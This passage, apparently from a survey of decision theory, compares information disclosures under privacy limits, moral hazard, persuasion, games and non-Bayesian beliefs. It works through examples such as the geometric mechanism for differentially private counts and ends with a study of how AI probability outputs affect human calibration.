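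Wang and colleagues show that if the trait has n values and the state still has two, an undominated disclosure needs at most 3n + 1 messages. They can compute the best disclosure for a given decision problem, but the number of linear programs to solve grows exponentially with n. They do not show whether a single disclosure is best for every decision maker in this case.

### Leaking first, then hiding the rest

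*Privacy-Constrained Signals* allows any number of states and a much wider range of privacy rules. A rule in this framework is a closed set of permitted experiments about the trait, and it must include every garbling of an experiment that it permits. The paper proves that every undominated disclosure is equivalent to one that the recommender can build in two stages:

1. She chooses an undominated permitted experiment about the trait, and sends a signal that reveals exactly that much about the trait and as little as possible about everything else.
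2. Given that signal, she adds an undominated disclosure that reveals nothing further about the trait.

The first signal has to reveal as little as possible because the second stage can only add information. If the first signal revealed more than the leakage required, the recommender would miss the disclosures that leave out the excess. Under complete privacy, the first signal reveals nothing and the second is a reordered quantile signal.

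The four messages for the twofold limit fit this construction. In the first stage, the recommender divides the applicants into two pools. Pool A contains two thirds of the older applicants, all of them qualified, and one third of the younger ones, of whom three quarters are qualified. Everyone else is in pool B. An employer who knows the pool can guess an applicant's age correctly two thirds of the time. In the second stage, the recommender applies the recipe for complete privacy within each pool, which gives messages 1 and 2 in pool A and messages 3 and 4 in pool B.

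She could also fill the pools at random within each age group. Pool A would again contain two thirds of the older applicants and one third of the younger ones, but each age group would have its usual share of qualified people in both pools. The first signal would reveal the same amount about age, and the second stage would again use the recipe. But an employer guessing whether an applicant is qualified would be right only 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent using the four messages in the table.

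Both versions are undominated in the sense of *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, because the state there includes the trait and a decision maker's payoff may depend on the trait as well as qualification. But for an employer who cares only about qualification, the table's four messages dominate the random version. So some of the candidates the two-stage theorem provides may be poor choices for people who have no interest in the trait.

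Allowing some leakage still leaves no single best disclosure in the three-state counterexample. The disclosures with b = 0 and b = 1/2 reveal nothing about age, so they are permitted under any limit on leakage. Each gives one of the two employers as much as full disclosure would, so only full disclosure could be best for both. But full disclosure reveals with certainty the age of every applicant with low or high ability, which any finite limit on the odds forbids.

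## Can one disclosure be best when only some decision problems count?

When only some decision problems count, fewer decision makers can prefer a different disclosure. Disclosures that Blackwell's order ranks keep their ranking, and some that it doesn't rank become comparable. If only one decision problem counts, all disclosures are comparable. Some classes between one problem and all problems cover most ordinary uses of a disclosure and are still narrow enough for one disclosure to be best.

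Erich Lehmann thought that Blackwell's class of decision problems was too wide. In *Comparing Location Experiments* (1988), he wrote that dominance in all decision problems is "too strong to provide a reasonable basis for comparison". Suppose a precise thermometer has an error that is uniform over an interval of 1 degree, a crude one has an error that is uniform over 1.5 degrees, and the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in a wide range. After a reading from the precise thermometer, the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval 1 degree long, so all possible digits after the decimal point are still equally likely. The crude thermometer leaves an interval of 1.5 degrees, which covers half of those possibilities twice and so makes them twice as likely as the rest. Someone who cares only about the digits after the decimal point therefore learns something from the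 crude thermometer and nothing from the precise one. Neither thermometer dominates the other, but only because Blackwell's criterion counts problems like this one, which hardly anyone faces.

The usual reply is that the designer of a disclosure often cannot know how people will use it. In *Universally Utility-Maximizing Privacy Mechanisms*, Ghosh, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2018) expect that learning users' preferences in advance is impractical in most applications. An agency that knew them would still have to answer the same question differently for each user, and every additional answer would weaken its privacy guarantee. A smaller class of decision problems helps only if the agency can be confident that its users' problems are in that class.

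### Differential privacy for a count

Suppose a health agency wants to publish how many people in its database caught the flu. If it publishes the exact number, someone who knows whether each person but one was ill can work out whether that last person was too. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's entry can affect what the agency publishes. For a chosen privacy ratio α between 0 and 1, the probability of any published result must be at least α times what it would be if one person's entry were different. With a ratio of 1, the agency can reveal nothing about the database, and with smaller ratios it can reveal more. Many authors use ε = −ln α instead, so α = 1/2 corresponds to an ε of about 0.69.

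Changing one person's entry changes the count by at most 1. If the published result depends only on the count, the rule limits how much the odds between neighbouring counts can change. When α = 1/2, those odds can change by at most a factor of 2, and the odds between counts that differ by 2 can change by at most a factor of 4. Under local differential privacy, the same limit applies to every pair of states.

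The *geometric mechanism* publishes the count plus a random whole number Z, where

probability that Z = z is (1 − α)/(1 + α) × α^|z|.

With α = 1/2, the published number is correct with probability 1/3, too high by 1 with probability 1/6, too high by 2 with probability 1/12, and so on, with the same probabilities for errors in the other direction. Changing the true count by 1 changes the error needed to produce a given number by 1, so the probability of that number changes by exactly the permitted factor. *Information Design for Differential Privacy* (Schmutte and Yoder, 2022) reports that the US Census Bureau has used this mechanism to publish counts of employed graduates.

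The agency can replace negative numbers with 0 and numbers above the database size with the database size. This loses no information, because all published numbers at or below 0 lead to the same posterior, as do all those at or above the database size. For a database of two people and α = 1/2, the mechanism is as follows.

| True count | "0" | "1" | "2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
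| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

With only one person in the database, the geometric mechanism is randomised response, which is the greatest permitted disclosure. With n people, the set of permitted posteriors has 2ⁿ corners, because a message can shift the odds between each pair of neighbouring counts by the full factor in either direction. A greatest disclosure exists only if this set is a simplex, which would have n + 1 corners, so there is none for two or more people. With ten people, the set has 1,024 corners, and the geometric mechanism uses 11 of them.

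### One mechanism for everyone who wants to be close

In a result first presented in 2009, Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless proved that the geometric mechanism is best for a large class of users. Each user has a prior over the count and must report a number. Her loss may depend on the true count, but for any given count it must never fall as her report moves further from the truth. This includes users who want to minimise the average error, the average squared error, or the probability of being wrong. For every such loss and every prior, the user does as well with the geometric mechanism as with the best disclosure the agency could design for her alone, among those that depend only on the count and satisfy the same privacy limit.

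To do so well, a user may have to reinterpret the published number. Suppose there are five people, α = 1/2, and a user is sure that the count is either 0 or 5 and considers both equally likely. If she takes the published number at face value, she is wrong two thirds of the time. If she reports 5 whenever the number is at least 3, and 0 otherwise, she is wrong one time in twelve.

In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a user thinks the count is equally likely to be 0, 2, 4 or 5, and her loss is the distance between her guess and the count, raised to the power 1.5. She treats a published 1 as a 2 but leaves a published 3 alone, even though she is sure the count is not 3, because 3 is only 1 away from both 2 and 4.

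The proof uses linear programming. Let x(i, r) be the probability that the user reports r when the count is i. The privacy limits and the expected loss are both linear in these probabilities. The user's prior and loss affect only what she minimises, so all users choose from the same set of permitted disclosures. That set is a polytope, and each user has a best disclosure at one of its corners.

The next step is to find out which corners can be best for someone. When the count rises from i to i + 1, the probability of each report can fall by the full permitted factor, rise by the full factor, or change by less. At a corner that is best for a user, the lowest reports have the full fall and the highest have the full rise, with at most one report in between that changes by less. Suppose this were not so. Then there would be a lower report l without the full fall and a higher report m without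 the full rise. If i is at least as close to l as to m, so is every smaller count. The agency could then move a little probability from m to l for all counts up to i without breaking the limits, and the user's reports would be closer to the truth. If i is closer to m, the agency could move a little probability from l to m for all counts above i. This is where the proof needs the loss to grow with distance. (A limiting argument covers losses that stay level over some distances.)

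The last step is to match these patterns with the geometric mechanism. If a user merges neighbouring published numbers into one report, such as treating both 1 and 2 as 2, the result has such a pattern. Ghosh and colleagues count the limits that hold exactly at a corner to show that every corner that is best for some user comes from such a merger. Each corner has its own pattern, so the user can reproduce her best disclosure from the published number. The polytope also has corners that no reinterpretation can reproduce, but none of them is best for a user in this class.

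The noise has to be a whole number. Laplace noise, which is continuous, is a common alternative that satisfies the same privacy limit. If the count is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and α = 0.01, a user who guesses the count is wrong 1 per cent of the time with the geometric mechanism and 5 per cent with Laplace noise.

### Is the count in the middle?

Outside this class of users, the geometric mechanism may not be best. Suppose there are two people in the database, each of whom independently had the flu with probability 1/2, so the prior probabilities of the counts 0, 1 and 2 are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. With α = 1/2, the agency could also use a disclosure with two messages:

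| True count | "central" | "extreme" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Neighbouring counts again differ by a factor of exactly two, so this disclosure is as private as the geometric mechanism. Schmutte and Yoder show that, with two respondents, the agency needs to consider only these two disclosures.

One user guesses whether the count is 1. Another bets on 0 or 2. She wins 1 if she is right, loses 1 if the count is the other number, and gets nothing if it is 1. A third estimates the count and wants a small squared error.

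| User | Geometric mechanism | Two messages |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses whether the count is 1: probability of being right | 7/12 | 2/3 |
| Bets on 0 against 2: expected winnings | 1/4 | 0 |
| Estimates the count: expected squared error | 5/12 | 1/2 |

The guesser sees a published 0 or 2 with probability 3/4. This lowers the probability that the count is 1 to 4/9, so she answers "no" and is right with probability 5/9. She sees a published 1 with probability 1/4. This raises the probability that the count is 1 to 2/3, so she answers "yes" and is right with probability 2/3. Overall, she is right with probability 3/4 × 5/9 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 7/12.

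Her loss does not grow with the distance between the report and the count. If the count is 0, a report of 2 is as good for her as a report of 0, since both mean "not 1". A report of 1 is worse, although it is closer. The theorem covers both the bettor and the estimator, so no disclosure with the same privacy would be better for either of them than the geometric mechanism.

No single disclosure is best for both the guesser and the bettor. Because of the twofold limit, the guesser can be right at most 2/3 of the time. To reach 2/3, every message must be either exactly twice or exactly half as likely when the count is 1 as when it is 0 or 2. Each message is then equally likely at 0 and at 2, so the bettor learns nothing.

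Problems like the guesser's can arise in practice. An engineer may want to know whether a measurement is within its normal range, without caring whether an abnormal one is too high or too low. So excluding payoffs that look strange does not guarantee that a single disclosure is best. That depends on whether the users care about the order of the counts.

### Users who need not report a number

Schmutte and Yoder prove that the geometric mechanism is also best for users who do not try to match the count, provided that their problems are *monotone*. In a monotone problem, the actions have an order, and higher counts favour higher actions. It is enough that the gain from switching to any higher action never falls as the count rises, a property economists call supermodularity. The theorem also holds under weaker conditions.

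For example, a school district must decide how many buses to buy when ω households have young children. With a buses, its payoff is −ω/a − ca, where c is the cost of a bus and ω/a is the number of households per bus. The best number of buses rises with ω, though it does not equal ω. The bettor's problem is also monotone, because the advantage of betting on 2 rather than 0 rises with the count. The guesser's problem is not monotone, because "yes" is better than "no" at 1 but worse at 0 and 2.

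The theorem assumes that users regard the people in the database as interchangeable. If they do, the agency loses nothing by looking only at the number of people who are ill. Ghosh and colleagues show that the theorem can fail without this assumption. In their counterexample, the database has three people, and one user's prior is the other's with two of those people swapped. Each user's best disclosure treats those two people differently, and no single private disclosure serves both users as well as their own best disclosures would.

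*Universally Optimal Privacy Mechanisms for Minimax Agents* (Gupte and Sundararajan, 2010) shows that the geometric mechanism is also best for users who have no prior, know only that the count lies in some set, and minimise their largest expected loss over that set. The loss must again grow with distance, and these users may need to randomise when they reinterpret the published number. In one example with three people and α = 1/4, a user who takes the truncated output at face value has a worst-case average error of 0.45. She can reduce it to about 0.40 by changing a 0 to a 1, and a 3 to a 2, about 18 per cent of the time.

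Their proof includes a simple test for whether a private disclosure is a garbling of the geometric mechanism. For every message, let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be its probabilities at any three consecutive counts. The disclosure is a garbling exactly when

(1 + α²)x₂ ≥ α(x₁ + x₃)

in every case. For the message "extreme", with α = 1/2, the left side is 5/4 × 1/3 = 0.42 and the right side is 1/2 × 4/3 = 0.67. The two-message disclosure therefore fails the test.

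The same test shows that a geometric mechanism with less noise dominates one with more for every decision problem. An agency can therefore give officials a fairly accurate figure and publish that figure with more noise added. Anyone who obtains both learns no more about the count than from the officials' figure alone. If the agency had instead added noise to the true count separately each time, people could combine the two figures and cancel some of the noise.

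### Beyond a single count

The result does not extend to most other statistics, even for users whose losses grow with distance. Brenner and Nissim (2018) prove in *Impossibility of Differentially Private Universally Optimal Mechanisms* that no disclosure is best for all such users if the agency publishes a sum of entries that can each be 0, 1 or 2, a histogram with three or more categories, or several counts together. These results hold for users with priors and for those who consider the worst case.

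Their simplest case has one person, whose entry is 0, 1 or 2. Any entry can change into any other, so the limit now applies to all three pairs of values. Suppose again that α = 1/2. For a user who thinks the three values are equally likely and wants to guess the right one, the unique best disclosure is the three-value version of randomised response, which gives the true value with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4. Another user is sure the value is not 2 and thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely. With a disclosure designed for her, she is right 2/3 of the time. With randomised response she is right only 5/8 of the time, because the message "2" is equally likely whether the value is 0 or 1. Since no permitted disclosure is strictly more informative than randomised response, the agency cannot fully satisfy both users.

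Brenner and Nissim find which statistics have no disclosure that is best for all users with priors. They draw a point for every possible value of the statistic and join two points if changing one person's entry can turn one value into the other. For a count, the points form a line. If the drawing contains a loop, no disclosure is best for all users. If it has no loops but some point has three or more neighbours, no disclosure is best for all users when the privacy limit is strict enough. Essentially only single counts fall outside both cases.

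For sums, adding noise to the true total may not be best even for a single user. Schmutte and Yoder consider a school district that needs to estimate the number of children under four in 100 households, each with 0, 1 or 2 such children. With ε = 1, the geometric mechanism gives an expected squared error of 5.09. The best noise added to the total reduces this only to 4.95, but a disclosure that also depends on how the children are distributed among households reduces it to 3.78. If the published result depends only on the total, all databases with the same total must produce it with the same probability, so the privacy limit also restricts pairs of databases that differ in more than one household.

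### Lehmann's order

These results all compare disclosures under a particular privacy rule. Lehmann's order compares experiments for monotone problems without requiring such a rule. The states must have an order, such as low, middling and high ability, and so must the signals. A higher signal must shift the odds between any two states towards the higher state, which statisticians call the monotone likelihood ratio property.

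Cheng and Kim (2024), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, describe Lehmann's order in terms of noise. Unlike in an ordinary garbling, the noise may depend on the state, but it must be at least as likely to produce high signals in low states as in high ones, so it can only weaken the link between high states and high signals. This kind of noise includes ordinary garbling, so Lehmann's order ranks every pair with the required property that Blackwell's order ranks, and others too. With two states, the orders coincide.

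Suppose a strict exam passes 20 per cent of applicants with low ability, 50 per cent of those with middling ability and 80 per cent of those with high ability. A lax exam passes 40, 50 and 80 per cent. A clerk could turn the strict exam into the lax one by passing a quarter of the low-ability applicants who fail. Lehmann's order allows this, so the strict exam is at least as good in every monotone problem. But the lax exam is not a garbling of the strict one, because noise that does not depend on ability would keep the three pass rates evenly spaced, and the lax exam's rates are not evenly spaced.

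Some employer must therefore prefer the lax exam. If the three levels of ability are equally likely, the probability that an applicant is middling stays at 1/3 whatever the result of the strict exam, but failing the lax exam raises it to 0.385. An employer with a cut-off of 0.35 who wants only middling applicants, perhaps because the best ones soon leave, gains 0.015 from the lax exam and nothing from the strict one.

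Lehmann used Karlin and Rubin's (1956) definition of monotone problems, in which each state has an ideal action that rises with the state, and payoffs fall as the action moves away from that ideal. Quah and Strulovici extended his results to payoffs with a property they call interval dominance. These payoffs are the widest class in Schmutte and Yoder's theorem about the geometric mechanism.

Schmutte and Yoder simplify both disclosures before comparing them. They could not apply Lehmann's order directly, because "central" and "extreme" do not correspond to higher or lower counts. Each number the geometric mechanism publishes concentrates belief around one count as much as the privacy limit allows, and they keep only that count. They reduce the other disclosure to the action the user would take, and actions in a monotone problem are ordered. They show that the count they keep is more informative,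 in Lehmann's sense, than the action, so a user can do at least as well with the geometric mechanism.

A smaller class also has a drawback, which Wang identifies in *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) by studying a decision maker who learns her problem before choosing one source from a set. Suppose that in every decision problem, at least one source in the set is as good as a fixed benchmark experiment, though the source may differ from problem to problem. Wang proves that a single lottery over the sources, with the same odds for every problem, then dominates the benchmark if the decision maker can see which source the lottery picked. So someone who has to choose before knowing the problem can still match the benchmark in every problem by using this lottery.

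This result fails if only monotone problems count. Wang constructs an example with four states in which, for every monotone problem, at least one of two sources is as good as the benchmark, but no fixed lottery over the two is as good as the benchmark in all of them. Combining two monotone problems does not always produce another monotone problem, so the separating argument behind Blackwell's theorem no longer works. The result holds again if the same source has to be used for several monotone problems at once.

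### Information for setting pay

Information can also help give someone else an incentive. In a moral hazard problem, for example, an employer cannot see how hard a worker tries. Effort makes a project more likely to succeed, and the worker's pay depends on a signal about whether it did. The worker's effort depends on his expected utility from pay in each state, so experiments can be compared by the combinations of these expected utilities they let the employer offer. Xia (2026), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, derives three orders from this idea, for three classes of problems.

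If there is no limit on payments and only the effort levels the employer can induce matter, the noisy test is as good as full disclosure. Let state 1 be success, and suppose the employer wants to pay a risk-neutral worker 1 on average for success and 0 for failure. She can pay him 1.5 after "high" and fine him 0.5 after "low". With two states, every informative experiment lets her offer any pair of expected payments.

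If the worker is risk-neutral but the employer cannot fine him, the reveal-or-silence experiment is better than the noisy test, however small r is. The employer pays 1/r when the experiment reveals success and nothing otherwise, so the worker's expected pay is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. With the noisy test, the cheapest way to create the same difference is to pay 2 after "high". The worker's expected pay is then 1.5 for success and 0.5 for failure, so the employer pays 0.5 more on average in either case. In this class of problems, one experiment is at least as good as another exactly when every posterior of the other is a weighted average of its own posteriors, regardless of how often each posterior occurs.

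The advantage of rare revelations disappears if the employer's budget limits the size of a payment, or if the worker is risk-averse and gains little from a very large one. Xia shows that, if effort does not change the worker's attitude to risk, the ranking for all moral hazard problems is the linear convex order, which is also the ranking for decisions with two actions. With two states, this order is the same as Blackwell's, so the reveal-or-silence experiment still needs an r of at least 1/2 to be better than the noisy test in every case. With three states, an experiment that reveals the state half of the time is at least as good for setting pay as one that always rules out a false state, although neither experiment Blackwell-dominates the other.

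### Decisions about a whole population

Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, considers a decision maker who has no prior and chooses one action for a whole population, such as giving everyone a treatment. The decision maker sees how often each signal occurs in the population but does not respond to individual signals. She judges each action by its worst expected payoff over all distributions of states consistent with those frequencies.

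For her, the noisy test is as good as full disclosure. If a share s of applicants are qualified, a share 1/4 + s/2 get "high", so she can calculate s exactly. In general, P is at least as good as Q for every such decision maker exactly when Q = PM for some matrix M, whose entries may be negative. Negative entries are allowed because someone who knows the overall frequencies can add and subtract them, whereas a clerk garbling an individual's signal could not use negative probabilities. The same condition applies to Xia's order, which concerns the levels of effort an employer can induce.

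In an example from Rosenthal, one experiment gives signal A or B with equal probability in state 1, B or C with equal probability in state 2, and always C in state 3. A second experiment reveals only whether the state is 1. Rosenthal's order ranks the first experiment strictly higher because the frequencies of A, B and C determine the shares of all three states. Blackwell's order does not rank the two experiments, because someone deciding about one individual may need to know for certain whether that individual is in state 1, and signal B can occur in both state 1 and state 2.

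Under a limit on mutual information, employers disagreed about whether the recommender should use the noisy test or the reveal-or-silence experiment. A decision maker who needs only the share of qualified applicants, and sees the results for the whole population, is equally well off with either, because with two states that share can be worked out from the population's results under any informative disclosure.

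## Whose interests does the guarantee leave out?

The guarantee that a disclosure is best for every decision maker covers only those who act alone, maximise expected utility, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and choose freely after seeing the signal. It also assumes that the signal costs them nothing and that their payoffs depend only on their own action and the state. These conditions exclude many people with an interest in what a recommender discloses, including the applicants and often the recommender herself.

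### Prices and rules

Suppose the noisy test costs 0.02, in units of the employer's payoff, and the reveal-or-silence experiment with r = 1/2 costs 0.04. An employer with a cut-off of 1/2 gains 0.125 from either, so she buys the noisy test because it is cheaper. An employer with a cut-off of 0.6 gains 0.075 from the noisy test and 0.10 from the reveal-or-silence experiment, so she buys the latter. An employer with a cut-off of 0.9 would gain 0 and 0.025, so she buys neither. Although the reveal-or-silence experiment dominates the noisy test, the three employers make different choices at these prices.

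A rule that dictates how to respond to a signal can make even free information harmful. An employer with a cut-off of 0.8 would reject everyone who takes the noisy test, because a "high" result raises the probability of being qualified only to 0.75. If company policy requires her to hire anyone with a "high" result, she loses 1/2 × 0.05 = 0.025 on average and would prefer no test.

### The person who chooses the disclosure

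In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially assigns guilt a probability of 0.3 and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor's payoff is therefore 0 when the judge's belief is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise, which is not a convex function of that belief.

| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
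|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 100% |
| The prosecutor's best | 60% | 70% |

No investigation can raise the conviction rate above 60 per cent. The judge convicts only when the posterior is at least 0.5, so if he convicts with probability c, the average posterior is at least c/2. That average must equal the prior, 0.3, so c can be at most 0.6. The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's best investigation, because half of the people he convicts are innocent.

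Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems by drawing the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the sender's payoff. The curve's height at the prior is the most the sender can achieve. For the prosecutor, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5 and is flat afterwards, and its height at the prior is 0.6. If a sender's payoff is convex, the curve is a straight line between certainty of innocence and certainty of guilt, and full disclosure achieves that maximum. If the payoff is a step, as the prosecutor's is, the best choice depends on the prior. If the judge already thought guilt 60 per cent likely, he would convict without any investigation, so full disclosure would reduce the conviction rate from 100 to 60 per cent.

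A recommender who wants her applicants hired is in the same position. In the example with two age groups, the best private disclosure labels a quarter of applicants "qualified" and a quarter "unqualified", and leaves the rest unlabelled, so an employer with a cut-off of 0.6 hires only a quarter. But the recommender could instead give a single label, "recommended", to the "qualified", the unlabelled and a third of the "unqualified". Five sixths of applicants would get this label and 60 per cent of those would be qualified, so the employer would be just willing to hire them all, but would gain nothing by doing so. The recommender could not get more applicants hired even if there were no privacy requirement and she could reveal age. She therefore has no reason to publish the disclosure that is best for employers.

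Even qualified applicants may prefer a noisier disclosure. The same employer hires half of them under the best private disclosure. If a fair coin flip replaces silence, she hires everyone with a "high", including three quarters of the qualified applicants, but her gain falls from 0.10 to 0.075.

In *The comparative statics of persuasion*, Curello and Sinander (2022) prove that a sender whose payoff becomes more convex, in a sense they define, never switches to a strictly less informative disclosure. With two states, any switch is to a more informative one. Suppose the prosecutor also gains k from convicting a guilty person and loses k from convicting an innocent one. His best investigation stays the same if k is below 1. When k is above 1, he would rather see an innocent person acquitted, so full disclosure is best for him too.

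### Several people who act on the same news

Information that could never hurt a person acting alone can harm everyone in a group. Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* that public information can destroy insurance. Suppose one of two farmers will harvest 100 and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one with the harvest. Each farmer's utility is the square root of what she consumes. If they agree in advance to split the harvest equally, each gets 50 for certain.

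Now suppose a public forecast comes before they can sign an agreement. If the forecast puts the first farmer's chance of having the harvest at q, she can still trade her risky crop for a guaranteed 100q, but the other farmer will not give her more than that. After a perfect forecast, they have no risk left to insure.

| Public forecast | Expected utility of each farmer |
|---|---|
| None | 7.07 |
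| Noisy test | 6.83 |
| Reveal-or-silence, r = 1/2 | 6.04 |
| Full disclosure | 5.00 |

Each farmer's utility after the forecast is 10 times the square root of her chance of a harvest, which is a concave function of the belief. Blackwell's ranking is therefore reversed, and the most informative forecast is the worst for both farmers. The forecast would do no harm if they signed before it arrived. It harms them because it changes what each farmer will accept, and therefore what the other can obtain.

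Comparing information in games also requires a different order, because players need to predict one another's actions as well as the state. Suppose two players each see their own fair coin toss, and the results match if the state is 1 and differ if it is 0. Neither result on its own reveals anything about the state, but the two together reveal it. The signals would therefore rank as worthless if compared player by player and as full disclosure if pooled, and neither ranking describes what the players know when they act.

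Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium and the Comparison of Information Structures in Games*, propose a condition called individual sufficiency. One information structure is individually sufficient for another if each player can be given a signal from both so that, once she has her first signal, her second adds nothing about the state or the other players' first signals. They prove that this holds exactly when, in every game where players may also receive further information, any outcome possible under the first structure is also possible under the second. More information shrinks the set of possible outcomes because players who know more are harder to persuade to follow a given plan. For example, a farmer who knows that she will have the harvest no longer agrees to an equal split. With one player, the condition reduces to Blackwell's order.

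Better information from one source may also reduce what other people disclose. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) consider two people with different priors. Roughly, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other's posterior closer to her own prior on average. A sender who would have to pay to disclose verifiable evidence may therefore withhold it and rely on outside information to persuade the receiver. Kartik and colleagues show that the receiver can be worse off when the outside information improves.

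### When failure is permanent

*Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, January 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to bank runs, sovereign defaults and revolts. In its model, several players share a public signal about a hidden state and update by Bayes' rule. Once the system fails, it never recovers and all later payoffs are zero. The players' behaviour changes abruptly at some belief, so that their actions risk causing failure just below it but not just above it. Before play begins, the players can add noise to the signal.

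Kirk concludes that greater precision makes collapse more likely, that some games have no sustainable equilibrium under full transparency, and that players who can choose will always add some noise. An equilibrium is sustainable here if the probability of failure by any given date goes to zero as the underlying noise vanishes.

The model still uses Bayesian updating but has no single decision maker. It also measures the probability of survival under fixed strategies, whereas Blackwell's theorem concerns the payoff from the best response to each signal. Under fixed strategies, survival is a step function of the belief, like the prosecutor's payoff, so information can be harmful. Suppose that depositors withdraw their money if the probability that a bank is sound falls below 1/2, and that a run always destroys the bank. If the prior is 0.6, the bank is safe without news. The noisy test has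 a 0.45 probability of giving "low", a result that lowers the belief to 1/3 and starts a run.

But the effect reverses on the other side of the threshold. If the prior is 0.4, the bank fails without news but survives 45 per cent of the time with the noisy test. So Kirk is wrong that information lowers survival at every belief near the threshold. The supporting proof mislabels a convex kink, where the slope rises, as concave.

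The two main examples do not establish the broader conclusions either. In the first, two players can continue or withdraw, and one withdrawal causes failure. Withdrawing yields zero and continuing never yields less, so there is an equilibrium in which both always continue, however precise their signals are. In the second, a colonial ruler sets taxes while watching for signs of revolt, and the colony does not act strategically. Because the ruler is a single decision maker who could add noise to a clear report herself, a clearer report cannot reduce her expected revenue, although it might lead her to take risks that shorten her rule. The model does support the narrower point that news can destroy something that survives only because people's beliefs are on the safe side of a threshold.

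### People who do not know the odds

Some people will not settle on a single prior. An employer who has no idea how many applicants are qualified might judge each plan by its worst expected payoff across many priors. If she follows the noisy test, she guesses correctly 75 per cent of the time whether or not the applicant is qualified, and so under every prior. Without the test, the best she can guarantee is 50 per cent, by tossing a coin.

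Li and Zhou (2015) prove in *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences* that Blackwell's theorem holds for a large family of uncertainty averse preferences, including most commonly used models of ambiguity aversion. They assume that the decision maker knows how likely each signal is in each state, can commit in advance to an action for each signal, and takes seriously at least one prior that gives every state positive probability. They also impose some technical conditions.

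One direction of the proof is easy. A dominant experiment lets the person achieve every set of state-by-state action probabilities that the dominated one allows, and someone who can commit to a plan is never worse off with more plans to choose from. The other direction uses her aversion to uncertainty. Li and Zhou contrast her with an extreme optimist who judges each plan by its best case over all possible priors. He already expects the highest payoff that any action gives in any state, so he values all experiments equally. Information never harms him, but his preferences can't be used to tell whether one experiment is a garbling of another.

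A cautious person who can't commit to a plan in advance may refuse free information. A variant of Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows why. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. A person who judges bets by their worst case must choose between betting that the ball drawn is black or yellow and betting that it is red or yellow. She prefers the first bet, which wins with probability 2/3, because the second might win with probability only 1/3.

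Suppose someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow before she chooses. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, the first bet wins only if the ball is black, and there may be no black balls at all, so she switches to red. She foresees that if she listens, she will win only on red or yellow. Her guaranteed chance of winning would fall from 2/3 to 1/3, so she would rather not know. If she could commit to the first bet, the information would not hurt her. Li and Zhou also identify sets of priors for which a person's plans stay consistent, and for these sets the theorem holds without commitment.

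### People who misread evidence

Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, considers people who distort each correct posterior by a fixed rule, and evaluates their decisions using the correct posterior. People who overreact can do worse with information than without it. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and a test moves the correct posterior to 9/16 with probability 8/9, and otherwise to 0. An employer with a cut-off of 0.6 should reject everyone, whatever the result. If she treats 9/16 as 5/8, she hires after the better result and loses 0.033 on average.

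Underreaction is less dangerous. An employer whose belief moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior never does worse with some information than with none, but she can do worse with more information than with less. Suppose one exam leads to a correct posterior of 0 with probability 1/3 and 3/4 with probability 2/3. A more detailed exam splits the posterior of 3/4 into 5/8 and 7/8.

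| Employer with t = 0.6 | Simple exam | Detailed exam |
|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Moves halfway, true gain | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| Moves halfway, gain by her own beliefs | 0.017 | 0.029 |

In the simple exam, she treats 3/4 as 5/8 and correctly hires. In the detailed exam, she treats 5/8 as 9/16 and turns away people she should hire. Judged by her own beliefs, though, the detailed exam is better. Whitmeyer proves that when people's distorted belief is a linear function of the correct one plus a constant, as it is here, they always value better information more highly, judged by their own distorted beliefs.

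The number of states determines which mistakes are harmless. With two states, an employer's true payoff at the correct posterior q is q − t if she hires and 0 if she rejects. More information never hurts her only if this function is convex, and a convex function cannot jump at beliefs between 0 and 1. Switching from rejecting to hiring causes a jump unless she switches at q = t. Between 0 and 1, she must therefore apply her cut-off correctly, always hire, or always reject.

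A person who always keeps her belief between 0.2 and 0.8 meets this condition at every cut-off. If her cut-off is between those limits, she decides correctly. If it is 0.9, she never hires, even when a disclosure proves that the applicant is qualified. More information cannot harm her, but the best disclosure may be worth nothing to her.

With three or more states, such caps no longer work, because the boundary between two actions can run in any direction across the triangle of beliefs. Whitmeyer proves that, among beliefs that give every state some probability, the person must either follow Bayes' rule or hold the same belief whatever the evidence. An earlier version of the paper, *Bayes = Blackwell, Almost* (2023), shows that the person can follow a different rule at the edges of the triangle. For example, someone may ignore all evidence that leaves every state possible but respond correctly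 once a state has been ruled out. For any number of states, Bayes' rule is the only rule of this kind under which more information never hurts and every strict improvement helps in some decision problem.

An experiment from November 2026 shows how much the presentation of information can matter to real people. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked 300 novices to judge the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. The participants first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 with predictions from an AI model that was right about 94 per cent of the time, and finally judged new images without help or feedback.

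Each participant saw one of three versions of the same model's output. The first gave the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. The second gave recalibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 100 per cent. The third gave only the predicted category. The outcome of interest was *calibration*, or how closely a person's stated probabilities match the actual frequencies.

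| Version | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
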